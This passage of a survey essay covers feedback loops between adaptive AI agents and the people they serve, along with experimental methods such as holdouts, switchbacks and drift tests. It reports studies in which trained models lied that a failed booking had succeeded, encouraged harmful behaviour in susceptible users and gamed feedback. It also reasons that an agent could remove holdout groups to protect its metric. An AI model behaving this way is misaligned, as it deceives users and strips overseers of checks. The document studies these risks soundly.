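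Adapting in context can also make an agent less safe. *LCO* (2026) gives a definition of in-context reward hacking, a term it takes from Pan and colleagues (2024). Let τ₁ be the record of the agent's first step and τₜ the record after *t* steps, and let *R*ₕ and *R*ₛ be people's scores for how helpful and how safe that record is. In-context reward hacking occurs when

*R*ₕ(τₜ) > *R*ₕ(τ₁) but *R*ₛ(τₜ) < *R*ₛ(τ₁).

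The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives the example of an agent that works from its own earlier social media posts and writes increasingly toxic ones to get more engagement.

*COBALT* (2026) tested language models on programming tasks by giving them feedback from incorrect tests of their code. The models could not alter the tests, so they had to either defend a correct program or change it to fit the feedback. Even the latest models at the time often showed in-context reward hacking. No people took part, so the study is evidence only about how easily feedback can sway an agent.

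### Learners that gain by changing their own data

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied when a learner meant only to predict will start influencing what it predicts. In their simplest test, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round.

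Suppose both numbers otherwise have a variance of 1. A learner that always predicts zero has an average total squared error of 2. Always predicting just over 0.5 for the second number adds about 0.25 to the error on that number but eliminates the error on the first, so the total falls to about 1.25.

Ordinary learners, which adjust their predictions to reduce the current error, almost never learned this. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often began predicting more than 0.5. The outer loop copied learners that scored well, and some scored well because they had influenced the data, although the loop did not search for ways to do so.

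A second test resembles the coupon shop's dilemma. One action raises the current round's reward by ½ but lowers the next round's reward by 1. Learners designed to consider only the current round usually took the immediate gain, but they often gave it up when an outer loop was added. In the shop, giving it up would mean not offering coupons, which the owner would welcome. An outer loop can therefore make an agent account for its influence on people, which may be good or bad for the operator and for those people.

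The third test used a simulated news recommender. Readers became more interested in whatever topic the recommender put at the top, and those who disliked the top article used the service less. With the outer loop, the recommender became accurate sooner, and readers' interests and the mix of readers changed faster. Above 60% accuracy, recommenders with the outer loop had changed their readers more than equally accurate ones without it. Within a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader remained.

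Krueger and colleagues wrote the formulas for how readers respond, so the test shows that a learner can exploit such a response but doesn't show that real readers respond this way. They also tried moving learners between copies of the environment so that none would benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in the first two tests but not for the recommender.

A company that repeatedly keeps whichever version of its agent gets the best live results runs a similar outer loop and may select for steering in the same way.

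### Training on users' ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open language model from Meta, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. In each round, simulated users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to conversations with the current version of the model. The researchers then trained it to produce more replies like the highly rated ones and fewer like the poorly rated ones, and used the new version in the next round.

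Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, users asked the agent to book a ticket, but its booking tool failed. Users could not see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the agent mentioned it, so the agent learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users described a temptation such as drug use and gave good ratings to replies that encouraged it.

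The researchers then made only 2% of users in this second setting reward encouragement, while the rest rewarded sound advice. The text introducing each user contained clues about their character, such as whether they were gullible or independent. The model learned to encourage harmful behavior in the susceptible 2% and to give the others sound advice.

A model gets the best ratings by targeting susceptible users in this way. If 20 of 1,000 users want encouragement and 980 want sound advice, encouraging everyone pleases 20 users, giving everyone sound advice pleases 980, and giving each group what it wants pleases all 1,000. A model that harmed all 20 susceptible users would still behave well in 98% of conversations. On standard tests for flattery and toxicity, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as the original.

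Adding examples of safe behavior to the training data did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the data, but it did improve scores on the standard tests. The researchers also had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the agent from falsely claiming success, but the agent learned to talk users out of booking instead.

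Williams and colleagues got similar results with other open models of up to 27 billion parameters. Their users were language models with fixed traits, so none stopped trusting the agent after discovering that they had no ticket. The simulated Netflix users in the earlier survey were also a poor match for real ones. The experiment is good evidence that an agent will find and exploit users who reward harmful replies, but weak evidence of how many such users exist.

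*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analyzed online comments and found that some people who noticed a chatbot's flattery stopped conversing with it and used it only for practical tasks. If these people also stop rating its replies, a larger share of the remaining ratings will come from people who like flattery, and a model trained on those ratings will flatter more. The comments don't show whether this happens.

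A chatbot may flatter users without having been through such a loop. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tracked sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users, through every saved stage of several openly published training processes. Sycophancy appeared to arise mainly while models learned from general text and example answers, before any training on people's preferences. This is consistent with the findings of Williams and colleagues, whose model already agreed with users' political views before their training and did so more strongly afterwards.

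### Competing for an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied agents that compete for customers, votes and attention. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for real products, statements for real political candidates and posts about real news stories. The language model GPT-4o-mini played twenty simulated people, who chose between two messages at a time. The researchers then trained each model once on the winning messages and, in the version shown here, on the audience's comments. Another language model checked the messages for false claims.

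| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Messages with false claims, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

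The table pairs gains and harms from the same training run, whereas the paper's abstract combines different runs for sales and elections. False claims became more common in five of the six cases, but they can explain little of Llama's success in sales. After training, only about one more pitch in 300 contained a false claim. Even if each of these turned a certain loss into a win, they would account for only 0.3 of the 5.9-percentage-point gain. The false claims seem to be mostly a byproduct of learning to write persuasively.

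El and Zou also asked real people to choose between product descriptions from the trained and untrained Llama. Participants preferred the trained model's descriptions in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to the simulated result. This confirms that the training made the descriptions more appealing, although the choices were hypothetical.

In one example, a trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. A customer who bought the case and found it was plastic might return it or avoid the seller in future. The simulated customers learned nothing from one pitch to the next, so the experiment cannot show whether false claims would still increase sales after customers had been misled a few times.

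### Customers who work on the shopkeeper

The main evidence of real people learning to exploit a language-model agent comes from Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Andon Labs, which tests AI systems, set up a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In the first phase, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose the stock, set the prices and talked to staff through the office messaging system.

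Staff talked the agent into issuing many discount codes, and it let other customers use those discounts to lower prices it had already quoted. It also gave away items ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. One employee questioned giving Anthropic staff a 25% discount when they made up 99% of its customers. Anthropic reports that the agent then announced that it would end discount codes but was offering them again within days. An argument could change its policy quickly, but only briefly, and staff still had good reason to ask for discounts.

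For the second phase, Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It gave the agent better tools, showed it what each item had cost, and instructed it to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. It also added a second agent as a manager. Weeks with losses became rare during this phase.

After the manager arrived, the shop gave about 80% fewer discounts and half as many free items, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The manager refused more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. For example, if discounts had cost the shop $500 a month and refunds $200, these changes would have brought them to $100 and $600, saving nothing. Anthropic suspects that the shop may have started making money despite the manager, and gives more credit to the new procedures and tools.

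Customers' behavior also changed. Anthropic writes that staff had begun to tire of asking for discounts, largely because they had moved on to other tricks. Some tried to buy gold bars below the market price. One convinced the agent, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a particular name for the manager, and the agent ended up announcing that an employee had become the shop's chief executive. The fall in discounts therefore partly reflects a change in what customers asked for, and a team that tracked only discounts would have overestimated how much the agent had improved.

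These customers were unusual because they worked for an AI company, and many were trying to find the agent's weaknesses or just having fun. Ordinary shoppers might never try such tricks, or they might persist longer because they wanted the money.

When staff lost interest in the agent, Anthropic handed it to reporters at the Wall Street Journal, who tried the setups from both phases. The reporters talked it into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). So a quiet period with one group of customers is weak evidence that an agent has become hard to exploit.

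Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026) reports that the project grew into AI-run stores and cafes within a year. These could provide evidence from ordinary customers, but only if enough people come. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays a report that Andon Labs' store there had no customers and was losing money.

### Agents that deal with other agents

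In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees each told a Claude agent what they wanted to buy and sell, and each agent got $100 to spend. The agents then bargained with one another for a week in December 2025 without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods.

The researchers ran the same market three more times, but the participants didn't exchange goods in these runs. In two of them, the researchers randomly gave each person either Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Across all four runs, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku for the same item when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. The average price was about $20.

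People hardly noticed the difference, rating Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant a fair deal. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results of the Opus run and 11 those of the Haiku run. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. Nobody lost money through having Haiku, because Opus represented everyone in the market that counted. Still, the result matters for feedback loops, because people who cannot tell that an agent is serving them badly have no reason to change their behavior, and the agent gets no signal that anything is wrong.

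*Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes more recent models competing in a simulated market run by Andon Labs. Each model ran a vending machine on the same street and could email the others. They all bought water for $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, and when the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. Claude Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and it then matched the lower price.

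The agents changed their policies within a single run and used messages to influence one another, which an agent that only sets prices cannot do. The simulated customers would all walk to another machine to save one cent, which real tourists would be unlikely to do.

### How much evidence there is of the complete loop

In the complete loop, people learn how an agent behaves and change their own behavior, the agent updates on that new behavior, and people learn again. Each of these studies covers a different part of the loop.

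| Study | People | How people's behavior changed | How the agent changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krueger and colleagues, news recommender | Simulated | Repeatedly, by a fixed formula | Repeatedly |
| Williams and colleagues | Simulated | Not at all | Over several rounds of retraining |
| El and Zou | Simulated, plus 925 choices by real people | Not at all | Once |
| Anthropic, Project Vend | Real | Over many months | In conversation, and when engineers changed it |
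| Anthropic, Project Deal | Real | No chance to respond | Only while bargaining |
| Сизов, vending machines | Simulated | Switched to the cheapest machine | Repeatedly, in response to other agents |

Project Vend is the only test in which real people and an agent each changed several times in response to the other. Staff found that asking for discounts worked, Anthropic made discounts harder to get, and staff tried something else. But engineers made the most important changes to the agent, whereas an agent tuned to a live metric would have adjusted itself. The model, tools and instructions all changed during the same months, and there was no comparison group, so we cannot tell how much each change affected customers.

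In these studies, the only direct evidence of the complete loop for language-model agents is therefore one uncontrolled case with unusually mischievous customers. It shows that the loop can happen, but not how often it does, how large its effects are or whether it stabilizes. The controlled experiments measure the agent's side of the loop more carefully, but none of them lets real people learn from one version of an agent and then interact with a version trained on their behavior.

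## Testing and choosing a policy when people adapt to it

A company with a live agent can run experiments on the complete loop, but the usual kind, an A/B test, misses part of it. The company randomly assigns users to policy A or policy B and compares the results. The difference shows the effect of the policy on people as they are now. The test can miss changes in habits that a policy has already caused, because both groups may share them.

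Suppose the coupon shop runs a test after 300 in every 1,000 shoppers have learned to wait for a coupon. It sends coupons to 1,000 shoppers and withholds them from another 1,000, the holdout group. The holdout shoppers don't know that no coupon is coming, so 300 of them wait too. The coupon group brings in $17,000 and the holdout group $13,500, so coupons appear to add $3,500. But 1,000 shoppers who had never seen a coupon would bring in $18,000, so the coupon policy costs the shop $1,000. Coupons would also have come out ahead, by $2,000, in a test run before anyone had learned to wait.

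### A different problem from interference

Researchers have paid more attention to interference, where the treatment of one group affects the results of the other. *When Does Interference Matter?* (Johari, Li and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a booking platform with a limited supply of listings. Suppose 80 of 100 rooms sell if everyone sees the old booking page and 90 sell if everyone sees a new one. In a test that splits users evenly, those who see the new page might book 48 rooms and leave fewer for the others, who book 37. The new page then appears to raise bookings by 30%, when the true gain is 12.5%.

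Johari and colleagues prove that the usual test keeps its normal rate of false positives if the change moves the chance of booking in the same direction regardless of how many listings remain. Interference can then exaggerate a gain, but it doesn't make the test more likely to find one where none exists. In the coupon test, neither group takes anything from the other, but the result still has the wrong sign because both groups expect coupons. Munro (2020) makes the same distinction in *Treatment Allocation with Strategic Agents*, arguing that strategic behavior calls for new kinds of experiment even without interference.

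Small tests of recommender systems have a related weakness. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) points out that when a new policy is tested on a few users, the system around it is still adapted to the old one. Video creators, for example, will not change what they make for a small test group. The paper predicts that this will usually favor the existing policy. It doesn't always, since a test in the coupon shop favors coupons whether they are new or well established.

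### How often short tests mislead

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Platforms typically run tests for three days to three months. Most of the experts thought an effect rarely changes sign between the short run and the long run. Researchers at Netflix reviewed 200 tests and found that in 95% of them, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months.

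The experts named three kinds of exception: changes to content quality, aggressive efforts to make money from players of online games, and some pricing tests. In one experiment, Facebook gave a random group of users a ranking that demoted clickbait and similar content less strongly. These users were more active than others after a month but less active after two years. In another, Facebook sent some people only the most relevant notifications. They spent less time on the site than the comparison group at first, but more after a year.

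This is reassuring about most changes to a website but less so about coupons, which are a form of pricing. Short and long tests can also agree on the sign of an effect and both be wrong. The coupon shop's test shows a gain of $2,000 early on and $3,500 later, and neither result is right about the policy as a whole.

### Long-lived holdout groups

A holdout group that lasts for months gives its members time to adjust to life without the policy. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis describes such a group at Facebook, whose members see none of the changes the company tests on everyone else. The company uses the group to measure the combined longer-term effect of many changes.

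In the coupon shop, a long-lived holdout group works only if its members stop waiting for coupons. If all 300 notice that no coupons arrive and go back to buying immediately, the group earns $18,000 and the test reveals the $1,000 loss. Each member who keeps waiting lowers the group's profit by $15 on average, because half of those who wait never return. If 67 or more keep waiting, perhaps because friends still get coupons, coupons again look better in the test. The shop also gives up whatever the policy would have earned from these customers during the test.

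A quicker approach is to predict the long-term effect. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) does this by combining a new test's early results with a large store of completed experiments. The prediction's accuracy depends on how closely the new policy resembles the old ones, so past tests of page layouts would be little help in predicting the effect of a shop's first coupon. According to Sigerson and colleagues, few platforms have enough long experiments to learn such predictions well, and it is often hard to find a better predictor than the short-run effect on the same metric. They conclude that there is no substitute for a well-run long experiment.

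### How Google measured what users had learned

Long tests are also difficult because the immediate effect of a policy can change while they run. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, had this problem at Google when they studied how people learn to ignore search ads or pay more attention to them. Seasons and system changes could change the immediate effect by more than the learning effect they wanted to measure.

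They solved the problem by showing both groups the same ads after the test. Any remaining difference in how often the groups clicked then had to come from what people had learned earlier. This design, called a post-period, produces no result until the test is over, which could take several months.

Another design let Google track users' learning as it happened. One group saw policy B every day. Each day, Google also showed B to a new random set of users who had seen policy A on almost every previous day. On any given day, both groups saw B and differed only in their past experience.

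The coupon shop could use the same comparison if it started before shoppers knew about coupons. Shoppers used to coupons bring in $17,000, while those getting one for the first time bring in $20,000, so the shop loses $3,000 when shoppers learn to expect coupons. Subtracting the immediate gain of $2,000 from that loss gives the correct long-run result, a loss of $1,000.

If the shop instead used a post-period without coupons, shoppers used to coupons would bring in $13,500 and the others $18,000, so learning would appear to cost $4,500. The shop would have to offset that loss with the $3,500 that coupons earn from shoppers who have already learned to wait. Using the first-period gain of $2,000 rather than the $3,500 would exaggerate the damage, because the cost of the habit depends on the policy in place when the shop measures it.

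The method assumes that people learn from their own experience. This is reasonable for ads, which people judge by seeing and clicking them, but less so for coupons, which shoppers can read about in the press. If everyone has heard about the coupons, both groups wait for them and the post-period shows no difference between the groups.

Google also identified users by cookies, small files that let a website recognize a browser. People delete cookies and use several devices, as *Measuring Ad Effectiveness Using Geo Experiments* notes, so some people in one group will have seen the other group's ads. Hohnhold and colleagues doubted that such faults explained their results, because ad quality predicted how users' behavior changed. Their conference paper, *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015), measured quality by how relevant an ad was and how good the page it linked to was.

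Across ten changes to Google's ads system, users' willingness to click moved gradually toward a new level, and a single learning rate fit all ten fairly well. In 2011, Google changed its ad auction to give more weight to users' satisfaction after a click. It later cut the number of ads on mobile search pages by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues report was good for users and the business. They add that short tests might have supported showing more ads.

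Their studies usually lasted about three months, and later work suggests that this can be too short. In *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) assigned almost 35 million listeners of the music service Pandora to nine levels of advertising for 21 months. Sigerson and colleagues report that effects after a year could be more than double those after two months. Estimates from ordinary records, without random assignment, sometimes had the wrong sign.

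Showing fewer ads may not be profitable for every company. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) hid 82% of ads from some of the 1,810 Facebook users in their experiment, and those users' time on the platform rose by only 6%. Time spent differs from willingness to click on ads, but a company mainly worried about losing users' time would have had little reason to cut ads as Google did.

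### Randomizing whole markets

A company can also assign whole cities or regions to a policy, so that people in each place adapt to the policy they live under. Munro suggests this when people learn about a rule from others in their own group but not from other groups. That assumption would fail if the national press covered the rule.

The main drawback is that a few dozen cities give much less precise results than millions of shoppers. Suppose profit per 1,000 shoppers varies between cities with a standard deviation of $2,000. The shop would need about 63 cities in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true loss of $1,000 at the usual 5% significance level. It could use fewer if it compared each city with its own earlier profits.

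Assigning whole markets also helps with interference, but people may adapt and compete at the same time. *Policy Learning with Competing Agents* studies people who change their behavior to win one of a limited number of places, which raises the standard others must meet. The paper gives a method for estimating how to improve the policy under this competition, and tests the method in a simulation based on records of American students.

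### Varying the policy over time

A company that cannot separate people into groups can compare two policies by switching everyone back and forth between them. Wu, Johari and colleagues show in *Switchback Price Experiments with Forward-Looking Demand* (2024) that shoppers who anticipate the switching can bias the results.

Suppose a shop sells 1,000 units a day at $100 and would sell 1,008 at a constant $99. Lowering the price would reduce revenue, because the shop must sell at least 11 more units to make up for a $1 cut. To test this, the shop charges $99 on a random quarter of days. Buyers know about the switching and value a purchase tomorrow at 80% of one today. By Wu and colleagues' formula, anyone who arrives on a $100 day and values the item at less than $101 waits for a cheaper day. Even if the shop counts only people who buy on the day they arrive, it records 992 sales on $100 days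 and 1,008 on $99 days. It concludes that a $1 cut sells 16 more units, so it mistakenly lowers the price.

More data with the same two prices cannot correct this. A large gap in sales could mean that buyers care a lot about price, or that they care less but are very patient. Wu and colleagues prove that a third price separates the two explanations. Suppose the shop charges $100 on half of days, $99 on a quarter and $98 on a quarter. Sales differ by 24 units between $100 and $99, and by 16 between $99 and $98. If nobody waited, the two gaps would be about equal. The 8-unit difference between them measures the distortion from waiting. Subtracting it from 16 gives the true effect of a $1 price difference, which is also 8 units.

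The correction works for small price differences and for buyers who judge the chance of a discount correctly. It is also noisier than the simple comparison, so it can be less accurate when data are scarce. But it is especially important when an agent keeps adjusting its price, because an error in the estimated response can push the price in the wrong direction each time.

A company can use the same approach to search for a whole policy. In Munro's version, the company announces one rule, gives people time to adapt, measures the average result and uses a statistical search to choose the next rule. This requires no theory of how people respond. However, each trial takes engineering work and weeks of adjustment, and a rule that happens to run in December may look better than it is. *Partially Performative Prediction* proves that small variations in a model can help an operator follow the best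 model even as outside changes alter which model is best, provided that the performative risk is convex. The guarantee is weaker when the model has more parameters and when the best model moves further.

### Detecting drift that the agent causes

Before using any of these designs, an operator may want to know whether people are reacting to the agent at all. Ordinary methods detect that data have changed but not why. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) proposes CheckerBoard, a method for detecting changes caused by the model's own predictions.

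The method divides the range of a feature into bands and gives every record in a band the same prediction, regardless of what the trained model would have predicted. After a set number of records, it swaps the predictions between bands. It then measures how the frequency of each kind of record changed during each period, and compares the changes where the predictions were correct with those where they were wrong. The effects of an outside cause would not be expected to follow the swaps, so a consistent difference suggests that the predictions are changing the data.

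A shop could test whether shoppers are abandoning carts to get coupons by sending coupons only for abandoned carts worth $50 to $100 one month and only for those worth $100 to $150 the next. If they are, abandoned carts should become more common in whichever price range currently earns a coupon. Holiday shopping might increase abandoned carts in both ranges, but the increase wouldn't switch between them on the shop's schedule.

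Gower-Winter and colleagues tested the method on data with simulated feedback. It detected the feedback more reliably when each pattern lasted longer, because people's response had more time to build up. When there was no feedback, it raised an alarm in up to 20% of runs, although the statistical threshold was 1%. If 10 of a company's 100 data streams contain feedback and the method finds 9 of them, at the worst rate it would also raise 18 false alarms among the other 90, so two-thirds of its alarms would be false.

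The method also requires the operator to make some decisions by an arbitrary pattern. This may be acceptable for coupons, but it would be hard to justify for loans or medical treatment. The operator can limit the harm by applying the pattern to fewer people, but that makes the feedback weaker and harder to detect.

### Randomized offers

Once an operator knows that people respond to its policy, it can choose one that gives them less reason to change their behavior. Munro shows that offering a coupon at random can earn more than always offering it. In his model, half of customers always buy, for a profit of $10 each. The other half always leave their carts and never buy at full price, but 75% of them buy with a $5 coupon, for a profit of $5 each. For customers who always buy, the trouble of leaving a cart to get a coupon costs between $0 and $10, spread evenly across that range.

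Let π be the chance that someone who leaves a cart gets a coupon. An always-buyer expects to gain 5π dollars by leaving, so a share π/2 of them leave. Average profit per customer is

5 + 1.875π − 1.25π².

The second term is the profit from reluctant buyers, and the third is the money wasted on people who would have paid full price. The firm earns $5.00 per customer with no coupons and $5.625 if everyone who leaves is guaranteed one. It earns the most, $5.703, when the chance of a coupon is 75%. Compared with guaranteed coupons, the firm makes 25% fewer sales to reluctant buyers but wastes 44% less money, because fewer always-buyers leave and fewer of those who leave get a coupon.

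An ordinary A/B test would not find this policy, because it measures how a coupon affects people who have already left their carts, but not how many more people will leave if the chance of getting one rises. When every leaver gets a coupon, the coupon raises profit by an average of 83 cents per leaver, so anyone relying on the test would keep sending it to all of them. When the chance of a coupon is 75%, the average gain is $1.36, and they would again decide to send more.

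Randomizing also has limits that the model leaves out. A shopper who can easily try twice has a 94% chance of getting at least one coupon. The shop could prevent this by permanently assigning 75% of customers to receive coupons, but customers would eventually learn which group they were in. The 75% would then behave as if coupons were certain and the rest would behave as if there were none, which would lower average profit to about $5.47.

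The gain is also small, at 1.4% over always sending coupons, and customers are worse off because they get fewer discounts. Munro suggests that sending coupons to 80% of eligible customers might have raised revenue at Alibaba. But in his model, half of the always-buyers start leaving carts when a coupon is certain, a far larger response than the Alibaba experiment measured. Learning is a stronger reason to randomize, since the shop can see what customers who leave carts do without a coupon.

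### Fixed policies and fewer updates

The coupon shop does best if it never offers coupons, but an agent that looks only at current shoppers will always see a gain from starting. A firm commitment prevents the agent from acting on that gain, although the airline estimates suggest that commitment is worthwhile only in some markets. Customers also have to believe the commitment, and the operator can no longer react when costs or competitors' prices change.

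Updating less often is a milder form of commitment. Suppose a buyer would gain $20 by buying now and $30 after a $10 price cut, but the gain loses 20% of its remaining value with each week of delay. Waiting one week for the cut is worth $24, so the buyer waits, but waiting two weeks is worth only $19.20, so the buyer pays the current price. Wu and colleagues describe this as the central idea in earlier research on pricing for strategic buyers, but they warn that when demand keeps changing, rare updates leave the seller with an inaccurate price. Updating less often also doesn't help when a fixed rule rewards waiting. If a coupon arrives a few hours after every abandoned cart, buyers learn to wait for it whether the agent updates daily or once a year.

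### Signals, secrecy and robust rules

An operator can drop signals that people can easily fake, or rely on them less, as the robust income rule in Kenya did with texts. But such a signal can still be worth using. In Munro's coupon model, using the easily faked cart signal raises profit by as much as 70 cents per customer over never sending coupons. If the firm ignores carts and sends coupons to a random half of all customers, it earns $4.69 per customer, less than with no coupons.

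Secrecy can help too, but only until people work out the rule, as the Chilean fish vendors worked out the inspectors' habits. Hiding a rule also keeps honest people from learning how to qualify. Publishing a rule does less harm if the rule is robust, but designing a robust rule requires some knowledge of how people will respond.

An operator without that knowledge could instead plan for the worst response. In Munro's model, the rule that does best in the worst case sends a coupon to every leaver, so it earns 8 cents less per customer than the best random rule. Munro notes that planning for the worst may still be safer if people respond differently after deployment than they did when the operator measured them.

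### Offers that the wrong people do not want

Non-monetary offers can reduce the incentive to game a rule, but among shoppers with full carts in the cart trials, scarcity messages and reminders were far less effective than discounts.

Another of Munro's models suggests that a better offer would appeal only to the customers the firm wants to reach. In the model, a firm offers a product upgrade to customers who complete a training course. Advanced customers want the upgrade and are profitable to the firm if they get it, while basic customers have no use for it. Some advanced customers take the course only to get the offer, but the firm wants them to have the upgrade anyway. Randomizing the offer would only reduce the firm's profit. It earns $6.875 per customer by making the offer to everyone who completes the course, compared with $5.25 if it makes the offer to a random half of customers. Offers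 like this are hard to find because most people who would pay full price also like a discount.

### A second metric

An operator can watch a metric that the agent doesn't try to raise. In the coupon shop, full-price sales halve while the recovery rate climbs, so an operator tracking those sales would see that something was wrong. Google's measure of users' willingness to click served a similar purpose and led the company to cut its mobile ads.

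Such a metric does not identify the cause of a change, since full-price sales also fall when a competitor opens nearby. It can also miss the damage. At Anthropic's office shop, a count of discounts would have missed it because refunds rose rather than discounts. The experts whom Sigerson and colleagues consulted preferred simple metrics to complicated indexes, partly because staff lose trust in a number if nobody can explain why it changed.

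The second metric stops being an independent check if the operator adds it to the agent's objective. Hohnhold and colleagues, for example, used their estimates of long-term effects to set what Google's ads system should optimize. Their model predicted responses to many changes in the ads but not to changes in the page's design, which they found much harder to predict. An agent that could change both might raise the predicted score without improving the long-term result, so the company would still need new experiments to check that result.

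### What the agent can run and what it cannot

An agent can carry out many of these measures itself, such as randomizing its offers, updating less often, ignoring a signal, calculating a robust rule or running the CheckerBoard test. But it might not choose to, because it may gain from the response it causes.

Suppose the coupon agent can decide whether to keep a holdout group. If all 700 leavers get coupons, 400 return, a recovery rate of 57%. If the agent withholds coupons from a random tenth, only 15 of those 70 return instead of 40, and the overall rate falls to 54%. An agent that keeps whatever raises its metric would eliminate the holdout group and lose the data that could expose the problem. Someone else therefore has to set the group's size and prevent the agent from changing it.

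| Measure | What the agent can do | What needs someone outside the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Holdout groups and post-periods | Apply the assigned policy to each group | Choose the groups and keep them in place when they lower the metric |
| Market-level tests | Run a different policy in each market | Prevent one market's policy from spreading before people have adapted |
| Randomized offers | Draw the offers at random | Set the chance, since current data favor raising it |
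| Fixed policy | Follow it | Prevent exceptions that would pay in the short run |
| Robust rules | Calculate the rule | Pay for experiments that measure how people fake |
| Second metric | Record it | Choose it and decide when to stop the agent |

Rewarding the agent for long-run profit would remove some of these conflicts, including the incentive to introduce coupons. But an agent that forecasts people's responses better is also better at steering their behavior. In the loan example, the policy that minimizes the bank's loss leads to extra defaults, and no test of that loss would count them as a failure. Someone who is not responsible for the agent's score has to decide which changes in people's behavior are acceptable.
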